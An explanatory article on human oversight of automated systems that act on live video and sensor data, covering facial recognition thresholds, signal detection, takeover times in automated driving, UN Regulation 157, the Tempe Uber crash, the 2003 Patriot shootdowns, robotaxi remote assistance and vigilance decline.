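# Human oversight of automated systems that act on live video and sensor data

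## What it means to supervise a machine that acts on live images

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches what the system does and can step in when it goes wrong. The systems considered here take in live pictures or sensor readings and act on them within seconds. Examples include software that brakes a car, a police camera that picks a face out of a crowd, and a program that marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan. The operator is the person assigned to supervise such a system while it runs, either on site or remotely. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on operators for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight for high-risk uses. Having an operator does not guarantee effective oversight, because the operator may step in too late, lack the necessary information, or use a control that has no effect.

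### From camera frame to action

British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in public places. It shows the steps well because the police have published their vocabulary for it. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, begins with the "zone of recognition". This is the part of the camera's view where faces are sharp and large enough for the software to use, so faces outside it never enter the process.

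The software computes a template, a set of numbers describing the features, for each face it detects. It compares the template with those of the people on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a preset level, the alert threshold, the software raises an alert and shows an officer the two pictures. Otherwise it deletes the template at once and blurs the face in the images officers see, as the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

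People judge the match only after the alert. An operator at the screen assesses it and passes it to an officer on the street, who decides whether to stop the person. Both should allow for things that spoil a comparison, such as glare, a head covering or a face turned down. This takes time, and the person keeps walking meanwhile. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) include the average delay between a listed person passing the camera and the alert. According to the guidance, acting on an alert always takes longer than that.

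People also shape the result before the camera is on, when they draw up the watchlist and choose the threshold, and afterwards, when they study the errors. Whether there is a pause between alert and action, however, depends on how the system is designed. Automatic emergency braking in a car scores frames against a threshold in much the same way, but it then applies the brake itself, so the driver can only respond once the car is already braking. Even where there is a pause, the person can be far from the scene. Computer Weekly reported that the Metropolitan Police plan to mount cameras on lampposts across London's West End by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them remotely.

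### Four jobs for the supervisor

An operator may have to approve each action before the system can take it, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. For example, the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes an officer on the street who compares two images and decides whether they match. Approval can catch an error before it affects anyone, but it takes a person's time for every alert.

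With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless the operator stops it. A factory robot with a stop button works this way. The system can act quickly because it doesn't wait for approval, but if the operator is distracted for a moment, the effect is the same as if they had consented.

Some systems handle the easy cases alone and pass the hard ones to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of welfare software that alerts a caseworker when income records conflict with the declared income. Remote assistance for driverless cars works similarly, with a person responding to a vehicle's request for help from a distance without steering it. One formal version uses "conformal prediction", in which the software produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the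 right one. If the set holds a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it holds several, a person picks. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the software to identify the hard cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that many systems cannot reliably judge the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody built in a way to hand over to a person.

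The remaining job is review after the event. The Metropolitan Police publish a yearly report on their facial recognition deployments, including the false alerts, which the BBC covered in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). Such a review comes too late for anyone already stopped, but it can change the next deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance. In a 2025 seminar talk recorded in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that monitoring may cover every output or only samples, and that a review may begin only when an affected person asks for it.

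### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

Any detector, human or machine, can produce four outcomes. If the target is present, the detector either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If it is absent, the detector either reports it anyway (a false alarm) or reports nothing (a correct rejection). *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies these outcomes to weapons, where the response is to engage or hold fire and a false alarm means engaging when no target is there.

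The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has measured all four for one face recognition product. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used street video from London and Cardiff in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras a total of roughly 4,000 times. The laboratory ran the video against a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, once with the volunteers on the list and once without them.

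| Alert threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.20% | 98.80% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.52% | 99.48% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.17% | 99.83% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alarms and nearly tripled the misses. The zero in the last row means that false alarms were rare, since 4,000 passes are too few to show that they never happen. Police watchlists are also much shorter than 180,000 faces, and the laboratory expects shorter lists to produce proportionally fewer false alarms. The threshold also affected who was falsely flagged. At 45, the false alarm rate was 3.52% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for white ones, while at 55 and above the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

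The trade-off exists because the two groups of scores overlap. A bad picture of the right person can score lower than a good picture of a lookalike, so wherever the line falls, some cases end up on the wrong side of it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, therefore separates two properties of a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups of scores:

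d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Better cameras or better software can raise d′. The criterion is the decision threshold, and moving it only exchanges misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

The best place for the line depends on how common the target is and what each mistake costs. In the theory, the detector should respond when the evidence is at least β* times as likely with the target present as with the target absent, where

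β* = [P(absent) ÷ P(present)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the harms of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that correct outcomes carry no extra value. Then β* is 999 ÷ 100, or about 10. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, β* drops to about 1 and the system should alert on far weaker evidence. Police reason in a similar way. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* (2024), the Metropolitan Police used a default threshold of 0.6 on a different product and South Wales Police usually used 0.62. No law set the threshold, and the Metropolitan Police's lead on the technology suggested lowering it during an event such as an ongoing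 terrorist attack.

The operator acts as a second detector after the machine, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the job in these terms in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The operator looks for the machine's errors, so a hit means catching a wrong alert and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. If operators were scored only on the errors they catch, someone who rejected every alert would get the top score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about people who check AI-written work, and proposes mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors. Operators also have their own thresholds. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, amounts to a threshold that is too lenient towards the machine, and Benk and Miller (2026) study how interface design can shift it.

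### Situation awareness

Unlike someone judging two photographs, a person who may have to take over a car or redirect an aircraft needs to keep track of events as they unfold. Researchers call this situation awareness. A model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) illustrates these parts with an air traffic controller, who has to notice the aircraft on the display, understand that two of them are on converging courses, and predict where both will be a minute from now. Each step depends on the one before, so a controller who has missed an aircraft cannot foresee its collision with another.

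Alerts help operators perceive events but do much less to help them understand the situation or predict what will happen next. An operator who looks up only when a tone sounds has to work out the whole situation from scratch while it keeps changing. Researchers cannot measure awareness simply by asking operators how aware they were, because people do not know what they failed to notice. A more reliable method is to freeze a simulation without warning and ask operators where everything is and what will happen next.

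### What an effective supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this, they argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

Causal power means that the supervisor can make a difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor lacks it if the stop button is broken or if nobody acts on their objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A supervisor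 who has the other three qualities but holds a grudge against certain university applicants could use those qualities to harm them.

These researchers hold that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. A supervisor who lacked any of the three was therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, whatever the job description said. The researchers do not offer this as a rule for courts. They also leave open how much of each quality is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts.

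Supervisors who mean no harm can still lose their good intentions if they see no point in the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role and a meaningful way to contribute.

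A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework measures effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe harm becomes, rather than by whether the person meets certain conditions. An alert, informed and well-meaning operator who is worse at the task than the machine might meet all four of the earlier conditions, yet make outcomes worse by intervening.

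Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into at least three layers, which they illustrate from a hospital:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. A designer might notice that accuracy is slipping as conditions change, and retrain the model.
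- Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

In every layer, people repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, and decide whether to intervene. One person may work in several layers, and a radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake should report it to those who can fix the cause. The EDPS considers the real-time layer potentially the most consequential because a person there can still act before the output takes effect.

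### From presence to measurement

Policy documents often ask for "meaningful" oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat the word as a synonym for "effective". The EDPS uses it for involvement that improves the system's decisions rather than serving as a formality or symbolic gesture. It gives the example of England's 2020 school exam grades, where an algorithm set about 40% of students' grades below their teachers' predictions and the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds two tests: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood and could influence it.

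The case of Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the High Court, shows how little the presence of human officers can achieve. The police system matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers who stopped him near London Bridge station doubted that he was the man on the list. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The officers had knowledge that counted against the alert and the power to let him go. Even if questioning is how police resolve a doubt, their presence did not spare him the consequences of the system's error.

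Each of the four conditions corresponds to something an evaluator can count.

| Condition | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does the operator's command change the outcome in time? | Share of stop commands that take effect before the harm; seconds from command to effect |
| Epistemic access | Does the operator notice wrong outputs and know the remedy? | Hits and false alarms on planted errors; answers when a simulation freezes |
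| Self-control | Does performance last through a shift? | Detection rate by time on duty |
| Fitting intentions | Does the operator act on a recognised error? | Share of recognised errors corrected, with and without quotas or penalties |

Police already test the software by putting staff on a "Blue Watchlist", sending them through the crowd and counting how many it finds. Planting false alerts among the real ones would test the officers in a similar way. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such experiments with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists or that the operator has been trained, but not whether the operator would catch an error and press the button in time. Experiments can show this, but they need specialist staff and a good deal of money, and the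 results may not apply to another workplace or after the next software update.

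## How much time a person has to intervene

An operator who notices an error and knows the remedy may still act too late. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervening still helps. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle, that last moment is the impact itself, because even late braking softens the blow. To avoid the collision altogether, the whole chain from sensor to brakes has to fit inside the budget:

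B > L_in + t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + L_out + t_machine

B is the time budget. L_in is the delay (latency) before a picture or sensor reading reaches the operator, and L_out is the delay before the operator's command reaches the machine. The four terms between them are the times the person takes to notice the trouble, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The last term is the time the machine needs to respond, for instance by braking.

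In practice the human steps overlap. A driver may move a foot to the brake before working out what is ahead, so adding up the time for each step can overstate how long a practised person needs. When the operator's time to intervene starts also depends on the system's design. If the software detects an object but raises no alert, that time starts only when the operator could have seen the object themselves.

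### A car at 29 metres per second

Suppose a car travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) detects a stationary lorry 203 metres ahead and immediately alerts the driver to take over. At that speed, the driver has 203 ÷ 29, or 7 seconds, before the car reaches the lorry. Experiments commonly use this time budget, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*.

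Firm braking on a dry road takes about 7 metres per second off the speed every second. The car then needs 60 metres to stop. At full speed it would have covered those 60 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so that is how much of the budget the braking uses up:

t_machine = v ÷ 2a = 29 ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 2.1 seconds

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. This leaves 4.9 seconds for everything else. A higher speed shortens this time because the car reaches the lorry sooner and takes longer to brake.

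*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides a statistical model of average takeover time, which is the time a person needs to resume control after a request or a hazard. In an urgent situation with an audible alert and no other traffic to consider, the model gives 1.95 seconds for a driver who is not looking at anything else and 2.71 seconds for one who is reading or watching something on a handheld device, with no network delay in either case.

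Suppose a remote operator faces a delay of 0.25 seconds in each direction and, already watching the feed, reacts as fast as the attentive driver. That reaction time is generous, because the operator cannot feel the car move. The last row of the table adds 5 seconds for an operator who is still busy with another vehicle.

| Supervisor | Delay in and out | Noticing to acting | Braking | Total | Distance needed |
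|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 0 s | 1.95 s | 2.1 s | 4.0 s | 117 m |
| Driver with a handheld device | 0 s | 2.71 s | 2.1 s | 4.8 s | 139 m |
| Remote operator, already watching | 0.5 s | 1.95 s | 2.1 s | 4.5 s | 131 m |
| Remote operator, busy for 5 seconds | 0.5 s | 6.95 s | 2.1 s | 9.5 s | 276 m |

In the first three cases, the car stops in time. The network delay adds about 15 metres to the stopping distance, less than the 22 metres added by the handheld device. In the last case, the car hits the lorry before the brakes come on.

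### What the takeover experiments found

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the experimenters asked participants to do. In one of the quickest experiments, participants only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after about 20 seconds.

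Many of the experiments compared two conditions while holding everything else constant, which is the best evidence of cause and effect. The table gives the average difference across those comparisons.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
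| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Any takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alert | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Someone watching a film may not see a visual alert. The delay from holding a device seems to be largely physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the alert.

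Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time. The average was 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or there were at least 15 seconds to spare, and 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as they could. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. Drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. Engineers therefore can't subtract a fixed takeover time from the time available, because drivers take longer when they have more time.

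In several of the experiments, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A later meta-regression of 51 studies, a method that estimates how each condition shifts the results across experiments, similarly linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes.

As in Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times in that analysis were shorter with alerts (by 64.7%) and longer when drivers had more time (by 1.8% for each additional second of budget). Contrary to Zhang and colleagues' results, urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7% longer, and heavier traffic with shorter ones. The urgency result is hard to reconcile with the analysis's own finding about budgets, and the direct comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' data are stronger evidence on that point. The effect of traffic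 is less clear, since other cars give a driver more to check but may also keep the driver more alert.

Nearly all of this work took place in driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and the set-up affects the results. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in the simpler experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do. Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. In one test-track experiment, every driver switched the automation off well before a roadworks zone and none crashed.

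### How large a budget drivers need

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to intervene. They treat this time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer, which covers the manoeuvre that follows and any error in predicting how fast the driver will be. Researchers recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments behind those recommendations, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after the takeover.

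Results improve as the time budget grows beyond the time drivers need to take over, but worsen once it becomes needlessly long, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The right length also depends on speed. One experiment found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues therefore favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and times its request to match. The car has to predict this before the driver has done anything, and the signals that might reveal a driver's mental state, such as heart rate, are still unreliable. It also needs early enough warning of the trouble. At 29 metres per second, a 15-second budget requires 435 metres of warning. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but sensors may not detect a stopped car that far away.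 Zhang and colleagues recommend developing longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, since new kinds of alert have only small effects on how fast people respond.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to plan for

Crashes come from the slowest responses, so the average takeover time can be misleading: a minority of people need far longer. In the lorry example, a driver with a handheld device takes 2.71 seconds on average and has 4.9 seconds available. About 6% of these drivers would take longer than 4.9 seconds and hit the lorry if individual times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. That standard deviation is similar to the spread in several of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

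Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the spread of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so a distraction that adds a second to the average probably adds more to the slowest responses. Their data still understate the problem, because some participants never responded and so had no takeover time to include in the averages. A driver who has fallen asleep is the extreme case. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to say what time budget would be safe.

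The slowest takeovers occur when the situation is not urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations, as cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). At 29 metres per second, a car travels 745 metres in 25.7 seconds. Some of those drivers could surely have taken over faster if they had needed to, but a system that has to work for every driver cannot depend on that.

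### Hands on the wheel

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another. That movement seems to be mostly reflex, so its timing doesn't show whether the driver has understood the situation.

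Danger can increase even after a person deliberately takes control. Wang and Zhou studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose assistance systems steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible for watching. They excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these, Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

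The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse. They tended to step in because a gap was already closing, and brakes take time to reverse that. But the handover does fall in the middle of the dangerous period. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou conclude that safety systems should keep assessing collision risk after the automation has disengaged, while the driver's braking builds up.

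### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies the length of the takeover period for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it.

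When the system cannot handle a situation, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. The car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. This manoeuvre normally brings the car to a stop. If a collision becomes imminent, the car must brake or swerve on its own.

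The car waits at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. If the driver takes 12 seconds to respond, the car will already be slowing down and will not have crashed. For events the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. The demand would therefore have to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

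The protection is weaker in other cases. For unexpected events, such as a load falling off a lorry, the car does not have to issue the demand until it has detected the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre at once. If it cannot reach the hard shoulder, it may stop in its own lane on the motorway.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to take over. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed their availability within the last 30 seconds. When a transition demand begins, the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens, but it cannot switch off a phone the driver is holding.

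The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested whether 10 seconds is enough time for a person to take over from a self-driving car. Ninety-seven people did eight trials each in driving simulators at two universities. The simulated car drove itself for two to four minutes while the participant read a magazine, solved a puzzle, watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. It then prompted them to take over because roadworks were coming up or a traffic jam had cleared. Participants had 30 seconds to respond and did not know about the 10-second rule being tested.

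Many drivers took over quickly, but some needed more than 10 seconds. A few were careful about putting things away, and even fitting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. Quick takeovers were not always good ones. Drivers using phones often had short takeover times because they started driving while still using them. Those reading a magazine put it down and took over quickly and consistently.

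Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers looked mainly at the road and the speedometer after the takeover request and rarely checked their mirrors. A driver who does not know what is behind or alongside cannot safely change lanes. The instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" may explain some of this, since it left people to decide what a safe takeover was. The researchers recommend clearer instructions and a display that explains why the car is asking for help. The test was also mild in that participants knew a request was coming and had been passengers for only a few minutes.

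### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system detected | What it predicted or did |
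|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | A vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | An unknown object (by lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | A vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | A vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
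| 2.6 | 45 mph | A bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | A bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object | Partly in the path; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle | Fully in the path, too late to steer around; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | A bicycle | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator took the steering wheel |

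The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. This took up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds before impact. A feature called action suppression took up the next second. Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that were not there, so they made it hold back for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it was to sound an alert and slow down gently, as it did in this case. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance might have acted as a backstop, but it was designed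 to switch off whenever Uber's system was being tested.

The alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds to respond. The shortest average time in Zhang and colleagues' collection is 0.69 seconds, so nobody could have responded in time. An alert at the start of the one-second suppression period would also have come too late to prevent the collision, though it might have allowed some braking.

An operator watching the road would have had a better chance. Police calculated that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car going 44 mph stops within the distance it would otherwise cover in about 1.1 seconds. If a person needs roughly 2 seconds to react, an operator who recognised the danger at least 3 seconds before impact could have stopped the car. It was dark, and nobody can be sure when a person would have seen Herzberg, but most of the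 street lamps were working.

The operator, whom Arizona prosecutors later charged, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. Uber's procedures told operators to hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens the time needed to act but not the time needed to notice a hazard. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

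Uber later rewrote the software so that it keeps an object's movement history after reclassifying it and brakes hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than 4 seconds before the impact. If Uber's estimate of its own product is right, the change would have gained far more time than any improvement in the operator's reactions.

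### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air-defence crews can be fully alert, unlike the operator in Tempe, and still lack the time to check the system's output. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired because they believed they were defending themselves. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

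In such a case, the speed of the supposed threat determines how much time the crew have. If a missile flies at 1,000 metres per second and the radar first detects it 40 kilometres away, it will arrive in 40 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. The crew have only the rest to find out by radio whose aircraft it might be. The machine's label also changes how much time they think they have. They could have waited if the screen had shown a returning aircraft, but it showed a missile heading for their own radar, so waiting looked more dangerous than firing.

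### Remote driving and remote advice

Robotaxis have no driver in the seat, so any human help comes over a network. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, seven US companies answered questions about this help in 2026. Most of them use remote staff only to assist the car, not to steer it. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car, at up to 10 mph.

The companies reported these one-way delays between vehicle and operator, in milliseconds. A dash means that the senator's office published no figure.

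| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The effect of a delay depends on the operator's job. A remote driver steers by an out-of-date picture and sees the effect of each correction only after the signal has gone both ways, so they may correct the same error again and overshoot. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office does not specify whether this is the one-way or round-trip delay. The difference matters because Waymo's overseas operators have a round trip of about 500 milliseconds. Speed matters too. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves 8.7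 metres at 29 metres per second, but 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote advice. If a vehicle has stopped at a confusing set of traffic cones, a quarter-second delay adds little to the several seconds a person needs to look at the scene and answer. The risk is that the scene changes before the answer arrives. For example, a pedestrian could step in front of the car before it receives advice to go ahead. The companies all replied that their vehicles would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. So the vehicle itself has to deal with any hazard that develops within a second or two, and the remote operator offers little protection if it doesn't.

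One case casts doubt on the companies' assurance. The NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection caused the error, but offers no evidence that it did. The operator may instead have misread the scene, which a faster network would not have prevented.

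Several of the companies' vehicles are designed to seek a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as a stop at the roadside, if the connection fails or becomes too slow. This works only if the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without the advice it was waiting for. A vehicle may also have to wait for a free operator, which can take far longer than the signal takes to travel. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles request help.

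## Attention and skill during long monitoring

Most of the takeover times above come from short experiments. At work, a supervisor may watch for hours at a time, over months, before the machine fails. Attention can lapse within a single watch. The supervisor can also lose track of what the machine is doing, and may eventually lose the skill to do the task without it. Reliable machines make these problems worse because they leave the supervisor with very little to do.

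### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss more signals as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to respond. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

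*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on attention during long monitoring for US airport security. Performance in Mackworth's test began to decline after about 10 to 15 minutes, and short breaks restored it. Participants did worse if they also had to listen for a telephone call.

Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. Speed and colleagues report that studies often find both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, which reduces false alarms as well as hits. They also cite a meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies, in which the loss of sensitivity depended on how fast events came and whether people had to compare each one with a remembered target or could see both at once.

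Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during long monitoring. Some think the task is so dull that the mind wanders, and others think constant concentration wears people out. The answer affects design, because giving operators something extra to do should improve their monitoring if they are bored and worsen it if they are exhausted. Mackworth's telephone result fits exhaustion better, though a second task can also distract operators.

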